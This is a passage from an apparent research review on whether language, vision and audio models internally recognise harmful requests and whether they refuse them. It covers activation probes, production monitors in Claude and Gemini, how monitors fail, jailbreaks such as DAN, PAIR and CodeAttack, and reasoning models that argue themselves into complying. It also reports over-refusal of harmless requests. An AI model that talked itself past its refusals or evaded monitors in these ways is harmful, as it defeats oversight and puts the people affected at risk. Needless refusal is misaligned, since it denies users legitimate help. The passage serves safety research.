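A change in the first token doesn't always change the answer. Deleting the direction lowered G by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's. Models can also refuse spoken requests less reliably than written ones. *RedVox* (2026), a comparison of speech models in several languages, found the lowest odds of a harmful answer when the input was text alone.

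### Fine-tuned audio models

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions, leaving the audio encoders unchanged. The effect depended on which questions they used. Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.6% of spoken AdvBench requests. Training on a random quarter of one dataset raised this to 5.4%, while training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, though still innocuous, raised it to 87.1%.

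They then measured a refusal direction in two of the models. For Audio Flamingo 3, it was the difference between the mean for 480 harmful requests that the original model refused and the mean for 40 that it answered. Because both groups were harmful, the direction should reflect refusal more than harm. After fine-tuning on audio, the average position of harmful requests along this direction fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34 in a late layer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so its direction depends heavily on a single example.

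Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. They have direct evidence for the loss of refusal, at least in Audio Flamingo 3, but they infer continued detection from the frozen encoder. Although the encoder still delivers the same information about what the speaker said, fine-tuning changed the language model's layers, and no harmfulness probe tested whether those layers still represent the request as harmful.

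The claim is plausible because fine-tuned text models keep a clear harmfulness signal at the request. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests also cut the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench to at most 0.6% in all three models. But that test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the models could distinguish them from harmless ones.

### When the harm lies in the combination

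A dataset meant to test the combination of image and request can often be solved using only the image or only the request. Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks and found such a shortcut in each. On two of them, probes given only the image tokens, which contain nothing about the request, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images.

To make the image uninformative, they paired benign and harmful requests with the same photograph, using 198 photographs. An image-only probe must then score 0.5. But a probe that saw the request with a blank grey image did better than one that saw the real photograph:

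| AUROC on same-image pairs | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Request only | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| Image and request | 0.939 | 0.907 |

The request-only probe remained accurate on pairs without any of 80 hazard-related words, so it was also using the way people phrase harmful requests.

A stricter test pairs each of two images with each of two requests, making a group of four combinations. In the paper's example, a dish is either fresh or spoiled, and the user asks for either a description of it or advice on serving it. Only serving the spoiled dish is harmful. A probe that uses only the request gives both serving questions the same score, and a probe that uses only the image gives both questions about the spoiled dish the same score, so neither can rank the harmful case first in more than half of the groups. Probes that use both ranked it first in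 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL and 93.0% for SmolVLM2.

This shows that the hidden states contain information about both the scene and the request, but not that the model has combined them. Suppose a probe adds one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act:

| | Fresh food | Spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
| Describe this dish | 0 | 1 |
| How should I serve this dish? | 1 | 2 |

The harmful case ranks first even though each point depends on only the image or only the request. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility by running the image and the request through the model separately and joining the two hidden states. Probes on the joined states still ranked 93.0% and 85.9% of groups correctly. Processing the two together could account for only the remaining 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points. A test in which opposite corners of the table were harmful would be harder, because no sum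 of separate scores for the image and the request could solve it.

By the final layer, however, the probes that read both inputs had fallen to 83.1% and 55.6%, below the probes on the joined states. The harmless requests also came from only eight templates, so a probe could have learned to recognize the templates rather than harm. In a separate test, probes trained on one public benchmark and applied to another had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67.

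Background sound can create the same problem in audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests harmless spoken requests that sound harmful until the model takes the background into account. Steering reduced mistaken refusals of these requests, but could also reduce refusals of harmful ones.

### Reading a harmful combination without controlling refusal

In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) tested whether models use such a signal to refuse. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse harmful combinations of image and request, then compared each combination with versions that replaced the image, the request or both with harmless substitutes. They used nine methods to find directions that separate the harmful case from the other three, and deleted each method's directions from the model's later layers. The table shows results for three of the methods and a random control.

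| Deleted directions | AUROC | Change in safe answers (points) | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | −10.5 | 95% |
| Logistic probe | 1.00 | −7.5 | 99% |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | −11.7 | 99% |
| LEACE | 0.87 | −26.3 | 6% |

Deleting the logistic probe's direction affected safety no more than deleting random directions did. Most deletions with a larger effect also made many answers incoherent. Deleting the four directions of greatest variation was a partial exception. It reduced safe answers by 24 points and left 90% of answers coherent, but that method finds directions without using the harm labels. Other changes to the hidden states removed refusals while keeping the answers coherent.

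The near-perfect AUROC again doesn't prove that the model represents the combination. If τ is the effect of the harmful image on the hidden state, ρ the effect of the request and ξ the extra effect of having both, the difference of means in this design is

ξ + (3/5)(τ + ρ).

Separate effects of the image and the request could therefore account for much of the separation.

### Four outcomes of recognition and refusal

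For explicitly harmful requests, Lee and colleagues had a language model judge each response twice, once for whether it showed awareness of the hazard and once for whether it refused. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, use a similar scheme under different names:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Genuine refusal / ideal guard | Informed compliance / alignment gap |
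| Not recognised | Blind refusal / reflexive refusal | Deflection / comprehension gap |

The two studies measure recognition differently. Lee and colleagues judge it from the response, so a bare "I can't help with that" counts as a blind refusal even if the request could be identified as harmful from the model's activations.

Han and colleagues' benchmark has 2,902 first-person video clips with harmful requests, such as a user of smart glasses asking where to hide a camera. Their "probes" are separate follow-up questions rather than linear classifiers. The model states what the user wants to do, whether it could cause harm, and if so, to whom and how. A language model then compares the answers with a reference.

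Overall, nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. Part of this 26-point gap arises because the models that understand more requests also tend to refuse more. Within individual models, the gap averages about 16 points, and in Baichuan-Omni-1.5 it is only 2.

Follow-up questions can miss cases where a model recognizes harm but doesn't say so. They can also overstate recognition, because a model may work out the harm only when asked. The activations during the original answer could help distinguish these cases, but Han and colleagues didn't examine them.

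### Results by model size

The best comparison across sizes comes from the three Qwen3-VL models that Li and colleagues tested:

| Share refused | 2B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in text, no image | 85.6% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Neutral request, harmful words in the image | 72.3% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| Neutral request, harmful picture | 56.3% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Unrelated harmless request, harmful picture | 41.6% | 25.4% | 24.8% |

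The 2B model refused requests with harmful pictures less often than the larger models when the user asked how to do what the picture showed, and more often when the user asked something unrelated. The gap between these two refusal rates grew from 15 points at 2B to 64 at 8B, then stayed at 64 at 32B. The number of safety neurons for text rose from 48 at 2B to 92 at 8B, then fell to 73 at 32B.

For video with speech, Han and colleagues provide one comparison of sizes within a model family, Qwen2.5-Omni at 3B and 7B. From the smaller model to the larger, the share of harmful requests understood rose from 31.2% to 46.9%, and the share refused rose from 13.4% to 23.4%. The share understood but still answered also rose, from 24.0% to 33.0%.

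These are measurements of refusals and stated answers. None of these studies reports how well a linear probe separates harmful from harmless images or audio at several model sizes within one family. Zhang and colleagues probed two models from different families, and most of the audio models that Foo and Lee tested are also built on language models from different families. The size law for text therefore has no counterpart yet for images or audio.

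## What internal signals reveal that behaviour does not

A probe can detect harmful requests well and still add little, because a chat model already refuses many of those requests. To find out what activations add, researchers have to compare the probe with the model's own refusals and a text classifier trained on the same examples.

### The matched false-alarm test

Lowering the probe's threshold makes it catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the probe flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model wrongly refuses, then count how many harmful requests the probe and the model each catch.

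Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

| Invented results | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | 400 | 50 |
| Probe at its original threshold | 700 | 300 |
| Probe at the matched threshold | 400 | 50 |

At its original threshold, the probe seems to catch 300 harmful requests that the model does not refuse. At the matched threshold, it does no better than the model, as each catches 400. Both catch the same 340 requests, and each catches 60 that the other misses.

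In general, let π be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Let h_ref be the share of those that the probe catches, and h_ans the share it catches among the harmful requests that the model answers. Then

gain = (1 − π) h_ans − π (1 − h_ref).

In the example, the gain is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.

Catching the 60 extra harmful requests could still be useful. An application that uses the probe as well as the model's refusals would stop 460 harmful requests, along with 50 to 100 harmless ones, depending on how many false alarms the two share. The matched test compares the probe with the refusals as alternatives, so it doesn't measure the value of combining them.

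### Fifteen models and 38 monitors

Mishra and colleagues ran this test on the same 15 chat models and reworded requests they used to compare probes with text classifiers. They tested 1,712 harmful requests and 536 harmless ones that had either jailbreak-style framing or alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The median refusal rate was 32.1% for harmful requests and 4.5% for harmless ones.

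The comparison covered 38 activation monitors, which differed in scoring method, training data and token position. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught at each model's own false-alarm rate. The linear probe and the two text classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Model's refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, request's last token | 22.5% |
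| Linear probe, request's last token | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, template's last token | 43.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

At the request's last token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the models' refusals did in 13 models, and it didn't catch clearly more in any model. The linear probe did about as well as the refusals.

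The choice of threshold strongly affects this result. When Mishra and colleagues set it using ordinary harmless requests, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful requests that the models had answered. However, it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests, so it was largely reacting to the rewording. The higher rates are therefore not strong evidence that the models recognise harm and comply anyway.

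Latent Guard, applied at the template's last token, outperformed the models' own refusals in 12 models. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the difference between the medians in the table. Latent Guard detected 94% of the harmful requests that the models refused and 18% of those they answered.

Part of this gain arises because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this search had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Latent Guard therefore gets credit for catching some requests that the model had in effect declined.

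The text of the requests contained more evidence of harm than most of these monitors used. Jev, a commercial model that judges a request against a written definition of harm, caught 66.8% of the harmful requests, including 52% of those the models answered. Its developer hasn't published its size or training data, so the reason for its advantage is unclear.

### Whether a monitor follows the request or the refusal

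A monitor can separate harmful from benign requests better than the model's refusals do, either because it judges the request better or because it measures the model's inclination to refuse more finely. To distinguish these explanations, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on only the requests that one model refused and the other answered. For each model, they computed the chance that its monitor scored a request the model refused above one it answered.

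The second model answered the requests that the first refused, so if both monitors rank the requests identically, their two results must add up to 1. For example, a result of 0.7 for one model would mean 0.3 for the other. A total above 1 shows that the monitors follow their own models' decisions.

Latent Guard had an excess of 0.05 at the request's last token and 0.42 at the template's last token. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal word had an excess of 0.49. Across the 38 monitors, those with an excess of at most 0.18 had a median gain of no more than 3 points over the refusals, while those with an excess of at least 0.25 gained 4 to 10 points. No monitor had an excess between 0.18 and 0.25. The monitors that beat refusal were thus mostly detecting the model's decision to refuse, including cases where it came close to refusing.

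Such a monitor can miss harmful requests that the model also misses. For example, when a request presented invoice fabrication as a matter of fraud prevention, Gemma-3-12B explained how people do it, and Latent Guard didn't flag the request at either position.

There are two partial exceptions. On persuasive requests, the linear probe at the request's last token had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and it scored higher in all 15 models. The activations evidently contained useful information that the smaller text model's embeddings lacked. When the only harmless requests were those with alarming words, the probe also caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did. But among harmless requests with jailbreak-style framing, the probe flagged 59% at that threshold, while the models refused only 4%.

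The per-model results can also be compared by size within four families of dense models. The AUROC comes from a separate set of 1,048 requests, and the other columns give Latent Guard's gain over refusal, in percentage points.

| Family and sizes | AUROC, request's last token | Gain, request's last token | Gain, template's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3: 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.69, 0.71, 0.74 | −9.3, −8.1, −9.6 | 13.3, 14.7, 16.3 |
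| Qwen2.5: 3B, 7B, 14B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.83 | −11.3, −12.3, −9.5 | 3.9, 7.4, 7.7 |
| OLMo-3: 7B, 32B | 0.84, 0.88 | −17.8, −12.4 | 6.4, 7.0 |
| Qwen3: 8B, 32B | 0.80, 0.85 | −6.7, −1.8 | 8.1, 11.1 |

AUROC rises with size in every family, which fits the trend in base models. But at every size, Latent Guard applied at the request's last token catches fewer harmful requests than refusal does. The gains at the template's last token also rise with size, but their confidence intervals overlap.

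### Why detecting a harmful request doesn't predict the answer

*Latent Safety Probes* proposes eleven checks for using a probe as evidence about a model's safety. It applies them to chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma families.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Training examples represent the intended concept | partial |
| The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the network | pass |
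| Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | pass |
| AUROC is at least 0.75 on unseen categories of harm | pass |
| Length doesn't explain the result | partial |
| AUROC is at least 0.70 on natural conversations | partial |
| The probe beats a classifier on the input embeddings by 10 points | pass |
| Training on shuffled labels gives chance results | pass |
| Effect of deliberate changes to the activations | reported without a pass mark |
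| Three methods of intervention agree on the size of effects | fail in all four families |
| Removing the direction preserves other abilities | pass in Llama, fail in Qwen3, untested in the others |

The length check matters because response length can predict an outcome better than a probe. In one test on Llama, length alone had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe.

The choice of baseline also changed the conclusion. Against a program that searched replies for 16 patterns of refusal, the probes had an average advantage of 0.39 in AUROC. But that program did worse than chance, so almost anything would have beaten it. Against dedicated safety classifiers, the advantage nearly disappeared:

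| AUROC | Probe | Best single safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.965 |
| Predicting unsafe answers | 0.83 | 0.842 |

The probes were much worse at predicting unsafe answers than at detecting harmful requests, because the two tasks can have different correct labels for the same exchange. For example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gave the request a score of 0.998, while a separate probe trained to predict unsafe answers gave it 0.069. Both scores were correct, since the request was harmful and the refusal was safe.

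A good overall score can hide this difference. In a later experiment, Llama gave 49 unsafe answers to 1,000 requests, half of which were harmful. Suppose all 49 were answers to harmful requests, and a perfect detector scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless request 0. Its AUROC for predicting unsafe answers would be 0.76, because the requests that got unsafe answers score higher than the 500 harmless requests and tie with the other 451 harmful ones. But among the harmful requests its AUROC would be 0.5, and 90% of the requests it flagged would have received a safe answer.

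A linear probe can predict a model's answer from its activations if it is trained on labels for the model's answers. In the same experiment, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Among harmful requests alone, the AUROC was 0.973 for Llama and 0.81 to 0.90 for the other three models. This is unsurprising, because the hidden state at that position mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The probe could flag an unsafe answer before the model writes it, but its output is not an independent judgement of the request.

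*Latent Safety Probes* also reports a result that supports using probes to detect harmful requests. On 800 requests from an unseen source, frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier. A sentence-embedding classifier would have been a harder baseline.

### Monitors in Claude and Gemini

A company monitoring a chat assistant has practical reasons to use activations even if the text contains the same evidence. The model has already computed its hidden states, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

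Their system guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

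In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. Because the larger classifier checks these exchanges, a first-stage probe can raise far more false alarms than one that blocks requests by itself. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a large classifier on every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers, it had one serious failure, and no single attack method obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions.

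The probe also seemed to add information beyond what text classifiers provided. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, though they chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the improvement may be somewhat inflated. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

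Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini for its users. Security experts labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify each request.

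| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it can miss a short attack in a long prompt. If 200 harmful tokens score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is 1.2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about −0.98 in one of 100,000. The selected probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score.

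The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, on a combined measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Sending the 8% of requests with the most uncertain probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the confidence intervals are wide. The probe generalised less well than Flash to attacks over several turns and to rewritten attacks. Attackers can find inputs that evade probes, as they can with other safeguards.

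Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found a similar trade-off in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, where they monitored the responses of Qwen2.5-32B. Text classifiers had higher AUROCs (0.995 to 0.996) than probes (0.965 to 0.982), but the best text classifier needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as one of the probes. Thresholds were a problem here too, since the probe with the highest AUROC flagged 19% of safe responses at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

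### Useful monitors and claims about comprehension

These monitors work, but their success doesn't show that the underlying models recognise harm by themselves. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and on one dataset it classified harmful requests better than Llama Guard 3. They conclude that the hidden states already contain safety information in linearly separable form. But a six-layer network can also learn nonlinear boundaries, and the researchers didn't compare it with Llama's refusals or with a text classifier trained on the same data.

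The labels used in training also determine what a probe detects. Suppose that one coordinate of a hidden state, x₁, is 1 if a request mentions a pathogen and 0 otherwise, and another, x₂, is 1 if it asks for laboratory steps and 0 otherwise. One company labels a request harmful only if it does both, and another labels any mention of a pathogen harmful. If a positive value means harmful, the probes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and x₁ − 0.5 match the two policies exactly. Only the second classifies a student's question about the history of plague as harmful, though both use the same hidden states. Neither probe shows which requests the model itself treats as harmful.

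Mishra and colleagues found that adding labelled examples changed the direction a linear probe learned at the request's last token. With 100 examples per class, that direction had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference of means. With 2,000, the cosine was 0.32, and the learned direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the reworded requests, compared with 0.74 for the difference of means. The extra examples changed how the probe combined the features in the hidden states. This agrees with the label law, in which error falls as labels are added even though the model stays the same. For the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the labels came from another classifier, which Anthropic had trained on its own definition of harm.

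A monitor that reads the response also has evidence that wasn't available when the model began to answer. Once the model has written part of a recipe for a weapon, a probe can detect the recipe, but that detection doesn't show that the model had represented the request as harmful.

A monitor can work even without access to the activations of the model it protects. Guan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B additional safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. Two kinds of jailbreak then succeeded 50% of the time on average. The researchers ran the model's completed answers through the separate 32B model, applied a probe to that model's activations, and blocked the answers it flagged. The success rate fell to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. This result is not evidence that the 14B model's activations distinguished harmful content from harmless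 content, because the probe did not use them.

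## Whether larger models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

A monitor can block a harmful answer without showing why the model gave it. In a comprehension failure, the model complies because it doesn't represent the request as harmful. In an execution failure, it represents the request as harmful and complies anyway. As in the studies of images and video, recognition and refusal combine into four outcomes:

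| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the request as harmful | It declines to write a fake news report about a government disaster. | **Execution failure:** with one late layer skipped, the same model writes the report. |
| Doesn't represent the request as harmful | It can't follow a harmful request in Hindi and declines because of the language. | **Comprehension failure:** it completes a programming task without registering the harmful request hidden in the code. |

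The news-report examples come from *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026). Models may often refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, as in the Hindi example. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited 200 non-harmful answers that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave to Chinese and Hindi requests. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% declined because of the language or were unusable.

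A model's overall tendency to refuse doesn't indicate how well it recognises harm either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website because its content was "debatable".

### What would identify each failure

An internal reading counts as recognition only if the harmful request scores above harmless requests with the same topic and similar wording.

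Researchers can also ask the model whether the request is harmful, and ask the same about its harmless counterpart. But a model can answer correctly for the wrong reason, so *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested separately whether models produce harmful text, detect it and explain the harm. After an attack that removed weights involved in refusal, Qwen2.5-14B was asked why a request for a message encouraging suicide was harmful, and it cited a supposed typo and an unclear definition.

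The strongest test is an intervention that repairs either the model's recognition of harm or its ability to act on that recognition, and leaves the other unchanged. Suppose a model refuses whenever its harm signal exceeds a threshold, and that the signal is normally 8 and the threshold 4.

| | Signal | Threshold | Restore signal to 8 | Restore threshold to 4 | Raise signal to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
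| Comprehension failure | 2 | 4 | refuses | complies | refuses |
| Execution failure | 8 | 10 | complies | refuses | refuses |

A steering experiment that adds a large amount of the harmfulness direction won't show which case applies, because raising the signal far above its normal level produces a refusal in both.

### Refusal lost in the later layers

Li and Harris studied models that save computation by skipping layers. In FlexiDepth, a modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small network controls which of layers 17 to 32 each token passes through. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many disguised requests, the modification raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.3% to 41.7%.

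A linear probe was trained at each layer on the hidden state of the final input token. The layer 16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger reading at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. This experiment appears to use FlexiDepth, so the figure doesn't describe an ordinary chat model.

The share of failures that were execution failures depends on how many of the 200 prompts got harmful answers, so it is not 62 out of 200. FlexiDepth's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 42% in one test and 50% in another. At those rates, 83 to 100 of the prompts would have gotten harmful answers, and the 62 execution failures would be roughly 60% to 75% of them.

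FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers, so skipping later layers doesn't change the model's representation of the prompt at layer 16. Any change in the outcome must arise after that layer. Li and Harris reversed the decision whether to run or skip one later layer at a time, and found seven cases in which two judges agreed that the outcome had reversed. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same.

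Restoring all the skipped layers had a much larger effect. Restoring them only while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 9.6%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring them throughout cut harmful answers to 7.6% and refusals of safe prompts to 7.2%, so the repair didn't work merely by making the model refuse more. These results are good evidence that later computation matters after harm becomes readable in the model's activations. They don't show whether the skipped layers turn a finished judgement into a refusal or complete a judgement that was only partly formed at layer 16.

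### Training the two signals together

*HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues, finds both kinds of failure among jailbreaks. They measured harmfulness at the request's last token and refusal at the template's last token in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (gives the model a persona without rules) | high | suppressed |
| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | negative | high |
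| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | suppressed | suppressed |

DAN is consistent with an execution failure, and CodeAttack with a comprehension failure. PAIR fits neither well, because the model complied despite a high refusal signal. The pattern is also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, because the paper describes PAIR's harm signal there as moderate to high in one place and negative in another.

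The signal along the harm direction was strong once the model had begun a harmful answer to a DAN or PAIR prompt. However, Chua and colleagues found that direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so the signal may reflect what the model has already written.

Their training method, also called HARC, tries to make both signals rise for harmful requests. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the corresponding value for refusal at the template's last token. For a harmful request, the method adds the penalty

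L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref).

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises only p_ref. For harmless requests, a different penalty pushes both values down to zero or below. The method also applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains the model to write refusals, and discourages changes to its harmless answers.

A judge rated answers to four kinds of jailbreak, and Chua and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen.

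Most of the gain in Llama came from refusal training that only protected harmless answers, not from the new penalties. On three of the attacks, this training lowered the average from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the penalties lowered it to 0.120. In Qwen, the training and the penalties each contributed about half of the gain. The penalties also treat the two signals separately, so they don't make refusal depend on the harm signal. HARC is therefore a useful defence, but it doesn't test which link had failed.

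The training helped least against CodeAttack, where Llama's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues suggest that it has little effect on hidden states nearly perpendicular to the two directions, but the gradient of a cosine is largest when two vectors are perpendicular. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts and the model didn't connect them with the harmful requests it was trained on.

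Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. HARC also raised Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate on CoCoNot, another test of needless refusal, from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Models that identify a harm and assist with it

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) compared recognition and assistance without looking at activations. Five open-weight models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, each received 140 scenarios in two versions. One version asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and the other asked for help causing it. The last column shows how often a model identified the harm well in one conversation but gave substantive guidance in the other.

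| Domain | Gave harmful guidance | Identified the harm and gave guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuse | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

These models could evidently recognise most of the surveillance harms in the analytical version, which indicated that there was a harm to find. Their answers don't show that they recognised it when a user presented the same system as an engineering project. Language models assigned the scores, and no humans checked them.

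A third explanation is that a model may recognise a risk and comply because its training permits the answer. Bugaud noticed that models assisted least with harms covered by specific US criminal laws. Even within the labour scenarios, models never helped exploit migrants but helped with worker surveillance 84.4% of the time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, where an answer with a warning is often reasonable.

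Whether such an answer is an execution failure depends on what the developer wanted the model to refuse. Testing the model on a plainly worded version of the request can help settle this. If the model refuses the plain version but answers a disguised one, and both give the same harm reading, it has probably failed to act on what it recognised. If it answers both, the developer may never have trained it to refuse that kind of request.

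### Recognition that changes during reasoning

Arguments inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could reverse its decision to refuse. Other reasoning models can change their judgement without such interference.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout models' reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Models that refused more reliably showed little or no drop. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10%.

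The probe measured refusal, not harm, so this result only suggests that the model recognised the harm and failed to act on it just before answering. The probe's refused examples came from AdvBench and its answered ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the high score during the reasoning could partly reflect discussion of a dangerous topic. The intervention shows that those heads suppress refusal, whether or not the model had recognised the harm.

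Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, measured recognition more directly. They tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 openly harmful requests. Before they were trained on subjects such as mathematics and code, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards the rate was 60% to 95%, but when asked, they still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. Since every request was harmful, a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

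In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning contained an argument for complying, such as that the user might be a researcher. Yong and Bach measured the effect of these sentences in s1.1-7B, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples. On average, such a sentence lowered the request's harmfulness, as perceived by the model, by 2.9 units and raised the model's compliance signal by 3.1. When they regenerated the sentence without the argument, perceived harmfulness changed by only +0.1 and the compliance signal by −0.2.

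The model therefore recognised the harm, then weakened that recognition with its own reasoning, rather than simply ignoring a constant harm signal. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction after the excuse restored many refusals. This fits that account, but a strong enough push could also restore refusals in a model that still recognised the harm and failed to act on it. For reasoning models, a single reading at the end of the request can't show which failure occurred.

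In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used models' written reasoning on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts to classify their failures. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1), the model had stated the risk and then overridden that judgement. In more than half of these cases, the model added a warning and answered anyway, which could reflect a learned policy that a warning is enough. Without those cases, only about a third of the unsafe answers would clearly show the model talking itself out of its judgement.

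### Reasons to suspect comprehension failures

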